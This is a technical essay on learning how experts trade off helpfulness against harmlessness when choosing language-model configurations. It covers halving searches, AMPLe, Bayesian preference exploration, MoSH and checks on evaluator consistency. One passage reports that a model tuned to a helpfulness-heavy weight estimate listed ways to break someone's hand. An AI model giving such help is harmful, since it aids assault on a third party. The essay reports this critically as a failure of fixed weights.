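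| Query | Other mixture (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Physician prefers | Remaining angles | Remaining weight on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | Most harmless | 45.0°–90.0° | 0–0.500 |
| 2 | 0.71, 0.71 | Most harmless | 67.5°–90.0° | 0–0.293 |
| 3 | 0.38, 0.92 | Other | 67.5°–78.8° | 0.166–0.293 |
| 4 | 0.56, 0.83 | Other | 67.5°–73.1° | 0.233–0.293 |
| 5 | 0.63, 0.77 | Most harmless | 70.3°–73.1° | 0.233–0.264 |
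| 6 | 0.60, 0.80 | Other | 70.3°–71.7° | 0.248–0.264 |
| 7 | 0.62, 0.79 | Most harmless | 71.0°–71.7° | 0.248–0.256 |

Seven answers narrow a 90° range to 0.7°. No method can guarantee this with fewer answers, because six can distinguish only 64 ranges, with an average width of at least 1.4°.

Any two mixtures placed symmetrically about the same midpoint would make the same cut. The table uses the pair that is furthest apart because their values differ most, which makes the question easiest to answer. Even so, the two weighted sums in the last query are so close (0.750 and 0.745) that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the physician would answer correctly only 50.1% of the time. The count of seven therefore holds only if the physician makes no errors.

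Other frontier shapes need more queries if the search relies only on where mixtures lie along the curve. When value falls faster on one side of the peak than on the other, an expert may prefer the mixture that is further from the favourite. If the expert prefers the left-hand mixture, the analyst can therefore conclude only that the favourite lies to the left of the right-hand one, which is why Hiranandani and colleagues need three or four queries per halving. An analyst who knows the scores can avoid the extra queries by calculating the weights at which each pair ties and choosing a pair that ties in the middle of the range. This method requires a frontier without large gaps, and errors in the scores would shift the points at which the range is divided.

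The resulting weights are also harder to interpret than a doctor's. If a doctor puts a weight of 0.875 on true positives, one missed cancer counts as much as seven false alarms. A weight of 0.75 on harmlessness means that one point of latent harmlessness counts as much as three points of latent helpfulness, but the size of a point depends on how consistently evaluators can tell configurations apart, so the same physician could have different weights in another study.

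### More objectives and some wrong answers

With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer cuts it with a straight line. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) introduces a version of the halving search for this case, called Active Multi-dimensional Preference Learning (AMPLe). The user chooses which of two responses they prefer overall, and other software must already have scored both responses on every objective.

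AMPLe starts by treating all sets of weights as equally likely. After each answer, it updates the probability of every set:

new probability ∝ old probability × (1 − γ) if the weights predict the user's answer, or × γ if they don't

Here γ is a number between 0 and 0.5 that allows for mistakes. AMPLe estimates the user's weights as the most probable set. For the next query, it picks the pair whose two possible answers are closest to equally likely. It estimates these probabilities from a random sample of weights because calculating them exactly would take too long.

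Suppose there are two objectives, γ is 0.2, and a user's first answer indicates that w is above 0.5. The upper half of the range then has 80% of the probability and the lower half has 20%. The best next cut is at 0.69, which leaves half the probability on each side. If the user's next answer puts w below 0.69, the range from 0.5 to 0.69 has 48% of the probability, the range below it has 32%, and the range above it has 20%. If the first answer was a mistake, later answers can still bring the estimate back below 0.5, whereas a strict halving search would have ruled out everything below 0.5 after the first answer.

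A more usual update would multiply by the logistic probability of the answer. Oh and colleagues show that this can fail, with an example user who gives two objectives weights of 0.1 and 0.9. In nearly all of the user's queries, the two responses differ only on the first objective, so the user picks the better one whatever the weights are, and the answer gives no information about them. But the logistic formula gives these answers a higher probability when the first weight is larger, so each one pushes the estimate of that weight towards 1. The user in this example never makes mistakes, but the update treats the answers as noisy. The example therefore shows the danger of misjudging how noisy a user is, which is easy to do in practice. It doesn't show that the logistic formula fails when the noise level is right.

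Oh and colleagues tested AMPLe entirely on simulated users. In their assistant task, the objectives were harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and the main simulated user weighted them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Reward models scored the responses. This table shows how often the estimated weights predicted the wrong preference when about 10% of the user's answers were mistaken:

| Method | After 10 queries | After 20 | After 100 |
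|---|---|---|---|
| AMPLe | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Chosen queries, logistic update | 5.8% | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| Random queries, AMPLe's update | 11.0% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Random queries, logistic update | 5.5% | 6.1% | 5.9% |

With error-free answers, AMPLe's figure fell to 0.3% after 20 queries. In the noisy case, random queries with the ordinary update did nearly as well as AMPLe after ten queries. The gap was wider on a summarization task with more mistaken answers (8.7% for AMPLe against 14.1% after ten queries). The researchers deliberately chose main users whose weights lay in a region divided by many of the available queries, but AMPLe also did best across a wide range of other weights. In another test, where summaries were scored on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, AMPLe converged on the right weights within 40 queries.

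They also proved that the estimate converges if γ is higher than the user's chance of error on the hardest query. That chance approaches 50% when two responses are nearly tied, and a γ of 50% would mean learning nothing. The proof doesn't show how fast the estimate converges.

### Preferences that no weights fit

Everything so far assumes that evaluators add up weighted scores. No weights fit a physician who prefers M to both A and B, so AMPLe would treat one of these sincere answers as a mistake. With γ at 0.2, it would rate weights between 0.45 and 0.55 as a quarter as likely as any others, because they contradict both answers. It would then infer that the physician cares mainly about one objective and recommend either A or B, even though the physician wants a balance.

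Metric elicitation doesn't face this problem with classifiers because their boundary can't bend inward, but that doesn't help a hospital unwilling to split its patients between A and B. Hiranandani extended the method to metrics with squared terms by estimating weights separately in several small regions. Curved utility functions can represent a preference for M. Before relying on weights, a study should include a few queries that compare a balanced configuration with each extreme.

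### Weights that change with the prompt

An evaluator may also weigh harmlessness more heavily for some prompts than for others. Oh and colleagues list fixed weights as a limitation, and the problem appears in one of their examples, which uses a prompt requesting the best way to break someone's hand. After five queries, the estimated weights were still far from the simulated user's, and the model declined and suggested seeking help. After ten queries, the estimate was much closer, and the model listed several methods. Assuming that someone who mostly values helpfulness still doesn't want help with an assault, a more accurate estimate of the user's usual priorities led to a worse answer.

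On an ordinary prompt, the weights may make little difference. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) compares a model's replies at harmlessness weights of 0.5 and 0.8. When a user wanted to repair a relationship, both replies gave the same basic advice in slightly different tones. When a user asked for a sexually explicit scene, the model declined at both weights but offered an alternative only at 0.5. Asking experts about benign prompts is thus a poor way to learn their weights, and weights learned from risky prompts may not apply elsewhere.

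*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) goes further and treats the weights as specific to each prompt and pair of responses. This may describe human judgment well, but weights that can change with every pair can fit any answer an expert gives about two frontier configurations, so they can't be used to predict the next answer. A useful model has to let the weights vary between types of prompt but keep them fixed within each type.

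*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies the weights by query for models that answer questions about images. For each query, GPT-4o chose one of five sets of weights, which ranged from helpfulness only to harmlessness only. A preference model trained on these labels predicted the weighted ranking of responses 96.3% of the time, against 79.1% for one that learned only a single overall score. The test labels also came from GPT-4o, so the result shows that a model can learn how GPT-4o changes the weights, but not that experts would choose the same weights.

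The PRISM data offer some evidence that people's weights aren't entirely specific to the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded several features of responses, especially length. But a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate those weights well. Using personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices together improved them by 1.11 points. The participants were crowdworkers, and the responses they rated weren't chosen to reveal their weights, so an expert answering well-chosen queries might provide more information.

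A hospital could estimate an expert's weights from questions about medicine doses, then test how well they predict the expert's choices on other dose questions and on plainly dangerous requests. It would need about 100 test comparisons of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 75%. At MedArena's average pace, these comparisons would take more than eight hours. Several experts could share the work if the hospital estimated each one's weights separately.

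## Narrowing the search to the trade-offs an expert wants

Mapping a whole frontier before asking what an expert wants can waste most of the work. For example, a hospital that would never deploy a model whose answers endanger one patient in ten doesn't need to know how helpful such a model could be. Researchers can instead learn the expert's preferences during the search and concentrate their tests on configurations the expert might accept. This requires fewer tests, but a few mistaken answers from the expert, or a limit set too hastily, can steer the search away from the best configuration before anyone has tested it.

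### Comparing outcomes instead of outputs

*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for experiments that take a long time to run, such as trying changes to a website on some of its users. The method alternates between two stages. In the experimentation stage, researchers measure a batch of configurations on every objective. In the preference exploration stage, an expert compares pairs of outcome vectors, which are lists of scores on all the objectives.

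An outcome vector for a language model might give the percentage of answers that clinicians found useful and the percentage they found free of dangerous or misleading advice, such as (84%, 95%) or (74%, 96%). The expert chooses between these vectors without reading any answers, which is quick but means trusting other people's judgment of what is useful or dangerous. The expert also has to understand the numbers, so percentages from ratings work better than latent scores, whose zero points are arbitrary.

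The method uses two Gaussian processes. One predicts the outcomes of each setting from the tests so far, and the other predicts the expert's utility for each outcome vector from the comparisons so far. The method searches for the setting whose predicted outcomes have the highest predicted utility. Because the two models are separate, the expert can keep comparing outcomes while no tests are running, including hypothetical outcomes that no setting has yet produced. The utility function doesn't have to be a weighted sum, so it can represent a physician's preference for M over both A and B.

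To choose the next pair, the software calculates the expected utility of the best option (EUBO):

EUBO(y₁, y₂) = the expected value of the larger of g(y₁) and g(y₂)

Here g is the unknown utility function, and the expectation is over the uncertainty about g that remains after the answers so far. Suppose the current utility estimates are 0.6 for M and 0.5 for A, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.3 for B, with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, EUBO is 0.67 for M and A, 0.81 for A and B, and 0.87 for M and B. The expert therefore compares M, which has the highest estimate, with B, which has the lowest estimate but could turn out to be much better.

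Lin and colleagues derived this rule from the value of an answer, which is the expected increase in the utility of the outcome they would then recommend. They proved that if the expert makes no mistakes, the pair with the highest EUBO is the most valuable one to ask about. If the expert does make mistakes, the value of asking about that pair is at most 0.43λ below the best achievable with error-free answers, where λ is the amount of noise in the expert's choices.

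The rule also avoids the problem in the earlier four-setting example, where qEHVI never compared setting 3 or 4 with setting 2. If there is a 30% chance that settings 3 and 4 are both good, EUBO is −0.05 for comparing them with each other and 0.225 for comparing one of them with setting 2.

Some outcome vectors are not worth asking about, such as 100% useful and 100% safe, which an expert would obviously like. Before each query, the software draws one plausible version of the outcome model and considers only pairs of outcome vectors that this version could produce. In the simulations, choosing pairs from a simple range for each objective tended to waste queries on unachievable outcomes.

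The simulated experts in these tests picked the worse outcome 10% of the time. They answered 25 queries in each of three rounds, and each round's answers guided the next batch of tests. Lin and colleagues' method found better configurations than its rivals, including one designed to cover the whole frontier, on the four main problems, which included car designs with up to nine outcomes. Only a search given the true utility function did better. When the simulated experts instead answered all 75 queries after the first batch of tests, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the three-round schedule. If the same holds for real experts, a physician could answer all 75 in one sitting. This would take about three hours at MedArena's average pace, and probably less because there are no model answers to read.

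### Making utility rise with every objective

*Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) models an expert's utility on the assumption that more of each objective is better. Suppose an expert prefers a model that is 74% useful and 96% safe to one that is 84% useful and 95% safe. Under this assumption, the expert must also prefer 80% and 98% to 82% and 93%, because the first option improves on the one the expert chose and the second is worse than the one the expert rejected, on both measures. The method infers this second preference from one answer, while a Gaussian process without that assumption may need several.

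Their utility model is a neural network with only positive weights, so raising any score can't lower the predicted utility. Training penalizes the network unless it rates the outcome the expert preferred above the other by a sufficient margin. To estimate uncertainty, they train several networks on the same answers and measure how much the predictions differ.

Wang and colleagues also changed two of Lin and colleagues' assumptions. They show experts only outcomes that a tested configuration has produced, because an expert might be disappointed to learn that a preferred option doesn't exist. Their simulated experts make more mistakes when two options have similar utilities, as the Bradley–Terry model also predicts, instead of erring at a fixed rate of 10%. Wang and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones and coped well with noise, and that the assumption about rising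 utility was critical to its performance.

The assumption has to be true, though, and it fails for some properties. Lin and colleagues give the example of a material that should be neither too stiff nor too flexible. Similarly, if a hospital measured caution by how often a model tells people to see a doctor, experts might want more of it only up to a point. The hospital could avoid this problem by measuring harmful answers directly.

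### Moving the favourite towards the frontier

Even with a good utility model, the search may settle on a configuration that is worse on every objective than a nearby one. In *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Ip, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) therefore add a third stage to each round, in which they adjust the promising configuration the search has picked in small steps that should improve all the objectives at once.

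Suppose a model has two adjustable settings. Raising the first by one unit would raise helpfulness by 2 points and lower harmlessness by 1 point. Raising the second by one unit would raise harmlessness by 2 points and leave helpfulness unchanged. Each objective's gradient lists the effects of the two settings on it, so the gradient is (2, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 2) for harmlessness. The algorithm finds the weighted average of the gradients with the shortest length. The weights are 7/13 and 6/13, and the average is (0.62, 0.92). Changing the settings by a tenth of this average would raise both objectives by about 0.12. If the shortest average is zero, no small change improves every objective, and the algorithm stops.

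The true gradients are unknown, so the software estimates them from the Gaussian processes and tests more configurations to improve the estimates. Ip and colleagues report that their method came closer to the frontier and to the best utility than competing methods on three mathematical and three engineering problems. With language models, the extra tests could be expensive if clinicians have to rate the outputs. The method also moves in local steps, so it can't reach a better configuration if getting there would first make one objective worse.

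### Hard limits and soft targets

Experts can sometimes say in advance what they would accept. In brachytherapy, which treats cancer with radiation from inside the body, a clinician may require a plan to cover at least 90% of the tumour and hope for more than 95%. Chen, Dullerud and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions*, first posted in 2024, turn these hard limits and soft targets into a utility function for each objective:

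- Below the hard limit, utility is minus infinity, which rules the configuration out.
- From the limit to the target, utility is (score − limit) / (target − limit), so it rises from 0 to 1.
- Above the target, utility is 1 + β × (score − target) / (target − limit), where β is between 0 and 1, so further improvements usually count for less.
- Beyond a saturation point, utility stops rising. In their experiments, this point is as far above the target as the target is above the limit.

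Suppose a hospital requires at least 94% of answers to be free of dangerous or misleading advice and aims for 97%. It also requires at least 60% to be useful and aims for 80%. With β at 0.25, the highest possible utility on each objective is 1.25. The table applies this to four mixtures of a helpful and a harmless model, with invented results:

| Mixing coefficient | Useful | Harmless | Utility (useful, harmless) | Largest weighted shortfall from 1.25 |
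|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64% | 99% | 0.20, 1.17 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 74% | 96% | 0.70, 0.67 | **0.29** |
| 0.6 | 84% | 95% | 1.05, 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 93% | 1.13, −∞ | Ruled out |

The last column uses the Chebyshev rule with equal weights, which ranks the 0.4 mixture first. A plain average of the two percentages would rank the 0.8 mixture first, even though it does not meet the harmlessness limit.

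Measurement errors matter when the limit is sharp. If clinicians rated 200 answers from each mixture, the 0.8 mixture would appear to meet the limit about a third of the time, and the 0.6 mixture would appear to miss it about a fifth of the time. A hospital with a real safety limit should therefore require the lower end of a confidence interval to meet that limit.

### From fifty configurations to five

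MoSH, the search method in the same paper, has two steps. The first finds many good settings within the limits. Like DSTS, it draws new random weights in each round, but it then measures only one setting. It chooses that setting using optimistic estimates for settings whose results are still uncertain.

The second step picks a short list of configurations for the expert. For any set of weights, the researchers divide the best combined utility on the short list by the best among all the configurations found. They want the lowest ratio across all weights to be as high as possible, so that whatever the expert's weights are, the list contains a configuration nearly as good as the best one found.

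Chen and colleagues tried this on a language model that had to be both concise and informative. Instead of retraining the main model, which had 13 billion parameters, they steered it with smaller models of 7 billion. They trained one small model to be concise and another to be informative, and compared each with an untrained copy. At every word, they added the differences to the main model's scores for possible next words:

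steered score = main model + θ₁ × (concise − untrained) + θ₂ × (informative − untrained)

The search varied θ₁ and θ₂ between 0 and 1.5. Conciseness was measured by the number of characters, rescaled from 0 to 1. GPT-4 rated informativeness from 0 to 100, and these ratings were rescaled in the same way. Both objectives had a hard limit of 0.5 and a soft target of 0.6. Each configuration's scores were averages over five prompts, such as a request for three tips for staying healthy.

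They compared MoSH with seven other ways of choosing configurations, including random choice and two methods that look for the whole frontier. After 50 tests, they measured how well each method covered the acceptable region, how many of its configurations fell there and how close these were to the targets. They report that MoSH did consistently well on the language model. Across 13 comparisons covering all their applications, it ranked in the top two every time on two of the four measures, and ten times on the other two. Five configurations generally provided over 99% of the full set's utility.

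The measures favour MoSH because they reward staying within limits that MoSH used directly, while the competing methods included them only through adjusted weights. Comparing the short list with MoSH's full set also can't reveal a better configuration missing from both. The researchers simulated the preferences by drawing weights that reflected the soft targets, so no human chose between the outputs.

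Two of their sample outputs show why a human evaluator would have been useful. Asked for three health tips, one configuration gave three short ones, and GPT-4 rated the answer 50 for informativeness. Another gave seven, four of them in brackets or added as a bonus, along with a confusing aside about power naps, and GPT-4 rated it 70. The second answer contains more information, but a person who wanted three tips might well prefer the first.

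### Letting the expert move the limits

An expert may not know which limits are realistic until some results are in. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, developed an interactive version called Active-MoSH, which works as follows:

1. The expert sets a hard limit and a soft target for each objective.
2. The software shows a short list of configurations.
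3. The expert moves one limit or target, or leaves them all unchanged.
4. The software converts the move into a ranking of the options on the list.
5. It updates its estimates of the expert's weights, limits and targets, and produces a new list.

When the expert moves a limit instead of making a pairwise comparison, a rule determines the ranking in step 4. If the expert moves a soft target, the options closest to the new target rank first. If the expert tightens a hard limit, the options that still meet it rank first, starting with the one nearest the limit. If the expert relaxes a hard limit, the options nearest the new limit rank first.

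The software then asks how likely this ranking would be under different weights, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings:

P(ranking) = the product, over every position in the ranking, of exp(score of the option there) / (sum of exp(score) for that option and all those below it)

The scores are combined utilities, such as the negative of the shortfalls in the table. The software treats the expert's limits and targets as uncertain too, because people can rarely give exact numbers.

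Suppose an expert has seen the 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 mixtures and raises the harmlessness limit from 94% to 95.5%. The 0.6 mixture now fails. Of the two that pass, the 0.4 mixture, at 96%, is closer to the new limit than the 0.2 mixture, at 99%, so the 0.4 mixture ranks first and the 0.2 mixture second. With the utility function from the table, this ranking has a probability of 59% if the expert's weight on helpfulness is 0.75, but only 40% if it is 0.25. The software therefore raises its estimate of how much helpfulness matters to the expert, even though the expert asked for more harmlessness.

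This makes sense if the expert considers anything above the new limit safe enough, but it is a mistake if they raised the limit because the safest option looked best. Leaving the limits alone is also ambiguous. Active-MoSH treats it as confirmation of its current estimates and raises their certainty, but the expert might just be tired.

A separate component, C-MoSH (called T-MoSH in earlier versions), checks whether a hard limit excludes valuable configurations. It relaxes one hard limit slightly and looks for configurations that would beat the best result so far on another objective while still meeting the other limits. In the table, lowering the original harmlessness limit by one point would allow the 0.8 mixture and raise the best usefulness from 84% to 90%. The expert sees this option and can reject it.

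### The user study

Chen and colleagues tested the full system on 21 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The participants chose AI-generated pictures of Albert Einstein or Barack Obama for the cover of an educational magazine. GPT-4o-mini scored the pictures on two objectives, realism and vivid colour, and the instructions described the balance between them that the editor wanted.

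Each participant used four methods in random order: moving limits, comparing pairs, ranking all the pictures shown and ranking only some of them. They continued until they found a picture they thought matched the description. Afterwards, they rated each method from 1 to 5:

| | Moving limits | Comparing pairs | Ranking all | Ranking some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 9.7 | 2.8 | 11.5 | 16.7 |
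| Mental effort | 3.75 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Ability to express preferences | 4.25 | 3.20 | 2.58 | 3.58 |
| Confidence | 4.50 | 3.83 | 3.50 | 4.00 |

Moving limits took more effort than any other method but gave participants more confidence. It also scored highest for expressing preferences, although the difference from ranking some of the pictures was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

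After two answers, people who moved limits had found better pictures than people who compared pairs or ranked all the pictures, with p-values of 0.05 after adjustment for multiple tests. They did not do significantly better than people who ranked some of the pictures. But two moves took about 19 seconds, enough time for seven pairwise comparisons, so this result doesn't show which method is better for a given amount of time. In simulations that adjusted for time, moving limits kept a large lead on a brachytherapy problem (0.97 against 0.77 for comparing pairs, where 1 is the best possible), but without C-MoSH it only tied with comparing pairs on an engineering problem. The simulated experts moved the limits towards an ideal result that the researchers had chosen in advance, but real experts may have no such result in mind.

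The researchers measured confidence through behaviour by dividing the number of rounds a person needed to find a good picture by the total number of rounds. Someone who stops as soon as a good picture appears scores 1. The moving-limits method had no significant advantage at first. In a follow-up, its score reached 0.82 by the fourth attempt, significantly above the other methods, but participants practised only with that method. In another comparison, adding C-MoSH raised the score from 0.62 to 0.80.

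Oddly, this measure can give a higher score to someone who takes longer to find a good picture. Someone who finds one in round 2 and stops in round 4 scores 0.5, while someone who finds one in round 8 and stops immediately scores 1. The researchers acknowledge that the score can also rise because people are tired.

They also had one specialist plan brachytherapy for three past patients, balancing six objectives within 30 minutes. By moving limits, the specialist found plans that averaged 11% better than those used in the clinic, on a score that weighted all six objectives equally. With the other methods, the plans were 18% to 20% worse. This test is more realistic than choosing magazine covers, but it involves a single expert in a field with established dose limits. Helpfulness and harmlessness have no comparable standards, so experts may find it harder to choose sensible limits for a language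 model.

### What each method asks of the expert

| Method | What the expert does | How it can settle too early |
|---|---|---|
| Preference exploration | Compares pairs of outcome vectors | Early mistakes or unrepresentative tests direct later tests to the wrong region |
| Monotonic utilities | Compares pairs of outcomes already observed | The expert can't show interest in a region nobody has tested |
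| Steps towards the frontier | Compares pairs of outcome vectors | The steps improve the current favourite without leaving its neighbourhood |
| MoSH | States limits and targets, then chooses from a short list | A limit that is too strict hides good configurations completely |
| Active-MoSH | Moves one limit or target at a time | The software may misinterpret a move, and C-MoSH looks only just outside the limits |

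When a regulator sets a minimum safety standard for a hospital, a hard limit is the natural choice, because experts don't need to rediscover the standard through comparisons. If nobody knows what is achievable, comparing outcomes is safer, because a single answer changes the estimates of the experts' preferences without ruling out any configuration. The two methods can also be combined by fixing a safety limit and having experts compare only the configurations that meet it.

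Some precautions reduce the risk of narrowing too early and take little extra work. The first batch of tests should cover the whole range of settings, and later batches should include a few configurations outside the favoured region. Before choosing, the expert should compare answers from the favourite configuration with answers from two or three frontier configurations that the search passed over. If the expert consistently prefers one of those, probably either the search has narrowed to the wrong region or the scores leave out something that matters to the expert.

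## Checking whether one evaluator's answers are stable

A physician who prefers the exact paracetamol dose on Monday may prefer the referral to a pharmacist on Thursday, although neither answer has changed. The searches described so far would rarely notice, because they seldom put the same query to the same person twice. Four checks can reveal this kind of instability:

| Check | What the evaluator sees | What it can detect |
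|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The same pair and question, later | Guessing, inattention and changes of mind |
| Rewording | The same pair, with the question phrased differently | Answers that depend on the wording |
| Order swap | The same pair with the sides exchanged | A habit of choosing one side |
| Cycles | All three pairs from a set of three configurations | Guessing, or a change of criterion between pairs |

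None of the four checks detects an answer that is stable but wrong. A physician who misremembers the maximum daily dose can pass them all, and so can one who interprets "helpful" in an unusual way.

### The same pair, three days later

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant and the other did not. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 51 pairs, a test–retest agreement of 68.0%. Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) for pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had first called it "slightly better".

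These are small numbers. Even if we ignore that only ten people took part, the 95% confidence interval for overall agreement still runs from 57% to 77%. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between strong and slight preferences about one time in six.

To work out what 68% agreement implies about a single answer, suppose that a person has a lasting preference about every pair, and that each answer matches it with probability r. If errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, then

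agreement = r² + (1 − r)²

because two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong. An r of 0.8 gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so 68% agreement implies that 80% of answers are reliable.

This is only approximate, because participants could also answer "about the same", and switching from a firm choice to a tie counted as a disagreement. If half of the 24 changed answers were switches to a tie, the remaining firm choices agreed 81% of the time, which would imply a reliability of 89%. Such switches may well be common. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), one annotator chose a tie and the other made a firm choice in 63% of disagreements, although these were different people rather than one person answering twice.

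A model can also predict people's choices more accurately than they repeat them, because errors in both sessions lower test–retest agreement, while a prediction only has to match one session. The researchers trained a model that predicted 72.8% of participants' "much better" choices, and they describe this as approaching the 73.9% agreement. Under the same assumptions, a perfect model of each person's lasting preferences would be right about 85% of the time, so theirs had room to improve.

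### What unreliable answers do to a search

The halving search for an expert's weights needed seven answers, all of them correct. If each is right with probability 0.8, the chance that all seven are right is 0.8⁷, or 0.21. Across the confidence interval for agreement, this chance ranges from about 0.07 to 0.38.

The obvious remedy is to ask each query several times and take the majority answer. With five independent repeats per step, the majority is right 94.2% of the time and the whole search succeeds 66% of the time, but the search takes 35 queries instead of seven. Raising the search's success rate to 95% takes 13 repeats per step, or 91 queries.

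*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) analyses this strategy and a more efficient one, which uses a new question each time and updates probabilities as AMPLe does. An answer that is 80% reliable carries at most 0.28 bits of information, so no method can reliably pick out one of 128 ranges with many fewer than 25 answers, though 25 is still far below 91.

Some mistakes also matter more than others. For the physician in the earlier example, who puts a weight of 0.25 on helpfulness, a wrong first answer would confine a strict halving search to mixtures the physician values at 0.71 or less, when the best is valued at 0.79. A wrong seventh answer would shift the estimated weight by about 0.01.

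### When repeating doesn't help

The 0.66 depends on Nowak's explicit assumption that each repeat of a query gets an independent answer. A physician may remember the earlier choice, or overlook the same line about double-strength syrup every time. Suppose one person always gives the same wrong answer on 10% of pairs. Because those answers never change, they raise test–retest agreement. An overall agreement of 68% would then imply that only 69% of answers are right, and five repeats per step would bring the search's chance of success to only 0.26.

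Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, call these "persistent errors". They correct for them by taking a vote among different comparisons that bear on the same question. This is easy to do on the quarter-circle frontier, where many pairs of mixtures test the same thing. The first step could compare the mixtures at 0° and 90°, then those at 10° and 80°, then those at 20° and 70°, with a different medical question each time so that the evaluator could not rely on remembering an earlier answer. However, the closer pairs are harder to judge.

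People may remember their choices less well than this worry implies. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 crowdworkers to choose the better of two AI replies in each of 20 trials and to explain some of their choices afterwards. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants objected in only 9% of these 200 trials, and one praised the reply they had rejected as "specific and accurate".

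Participants may have noticed swaps without mentioning them, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps and some explanations described the reply the person had really chosen. Participants also didn't choose a second time, so the experiment can't show how often choices change. It does show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a stable preference. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which such swaps changed people's later choices, which is a good reason to hide an evaluator's past answers until the study is over.

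Near-ties are a separate problem, because repeating a question doesn't help when the person is guessing. A person could reach 68% agreement by being certain about 36% of pairs and guessing on the other 64%, and the majority of five guesses is no more reliable than one. A halving search makes this worse by choosing pairs that are closer and closer in value. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the physician in the example would answer all seven queries correctly about 1.0% of the time, and repeating each query five times would raise this only to 1.2%.

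When an expert's answers to repeats of a pair split evenly, it is more useful to record a tie than to keep repeating the pair. If the expert values two mixtures almost equally, choosing the wrong one does little harm.

### Changing the wording or the sides

Rewording a question must not change what the evaluator is judging. Ghafouri and colleagues give "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a valid pair. Changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" is invalid because it adds a second criterion. In the feverish toddler example, researchers could ask which answer is less likely to hurt the child and, in a later session, which is more likely to. An evaluator who picks the same answer both times has contradicted themselves or misread a question.

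Some answers will change even when a question is repeated word for word, so the test is whether rewording it changes more of them. If agreement is 68% on exact repeats and 66% on reworded ones, there is no sign that wording matters.

The lack of such a baseline limits one of Ghafouri and colleagues' own results. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. A person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version. But nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so some of these differences may be ordinary noise.

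The averages help to separate consistent shifts in ratings from noise. The reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording, or some real difference between the requests, pushed ratings in one direction. For two prompts about finding flaws in software, 22.2% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so those gaps look much more like noise.

Changes to the interface or the evaluator's training can have similar effects. The experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shifted the preferences people expressed by altering the interface and their training, without changing the underlying reward. A team that redesigns its survey page halfway through a study should therefore repeat some earlier queries on the new page.

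An answer's position can also affect whether people choose it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites survey research in which respondents favoured the first or the last option, depending on the task. Wu describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position as a reason.

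If an evaluator tends to pick the answer on one side, randomizing the order stops this from favouring one configuration on average, but the evaluator's answers are still unreliable. Half of the repeated comparisons should therefore keep the original order and half should reverse it. An evaluator who always picks the left-hand answer would choose the same configuration as before in 100% of the first half and 0% of the second.

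### Looking for cycles

If an evaluator prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no ranking fits all three answers. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) recommends counting such cycles as an easier way to measure one annotator's consistency, because it doesn't require a second session.

If an evaluator has compared every pair, the count follows from the number of comparisons each configuration won:

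cycles = number of triples − sum of wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2

Here wᵢ is the number of wins for configuration i. The formula works because every triple without a cycle has exactly one configuration that beats the other two. The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cycles to the largest possible number of cycles. It is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) uses this coefficient to test language models.

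Suppose a physician prefers A to M, M to B and B to A, and prefers all three to C. A, M and B each win two comparisons and C wins none, so there is 4 − 3 = 1 cycle. With four configurations there can be at most two cycles, so the coefficient is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

That result means little with so few configurations. Someone who flipped a coin for all six comparisons would average one cycle and would have none 37.5% of the time. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people prefer labels on maps, addresses this by using software that calculates both each participant's coefficient and the number of cycles expected from random choices. With eight configurations and 28 comparisons, random choices would produce an average of 14 cycles, and the chance of producing none is about 1 in 6,700.

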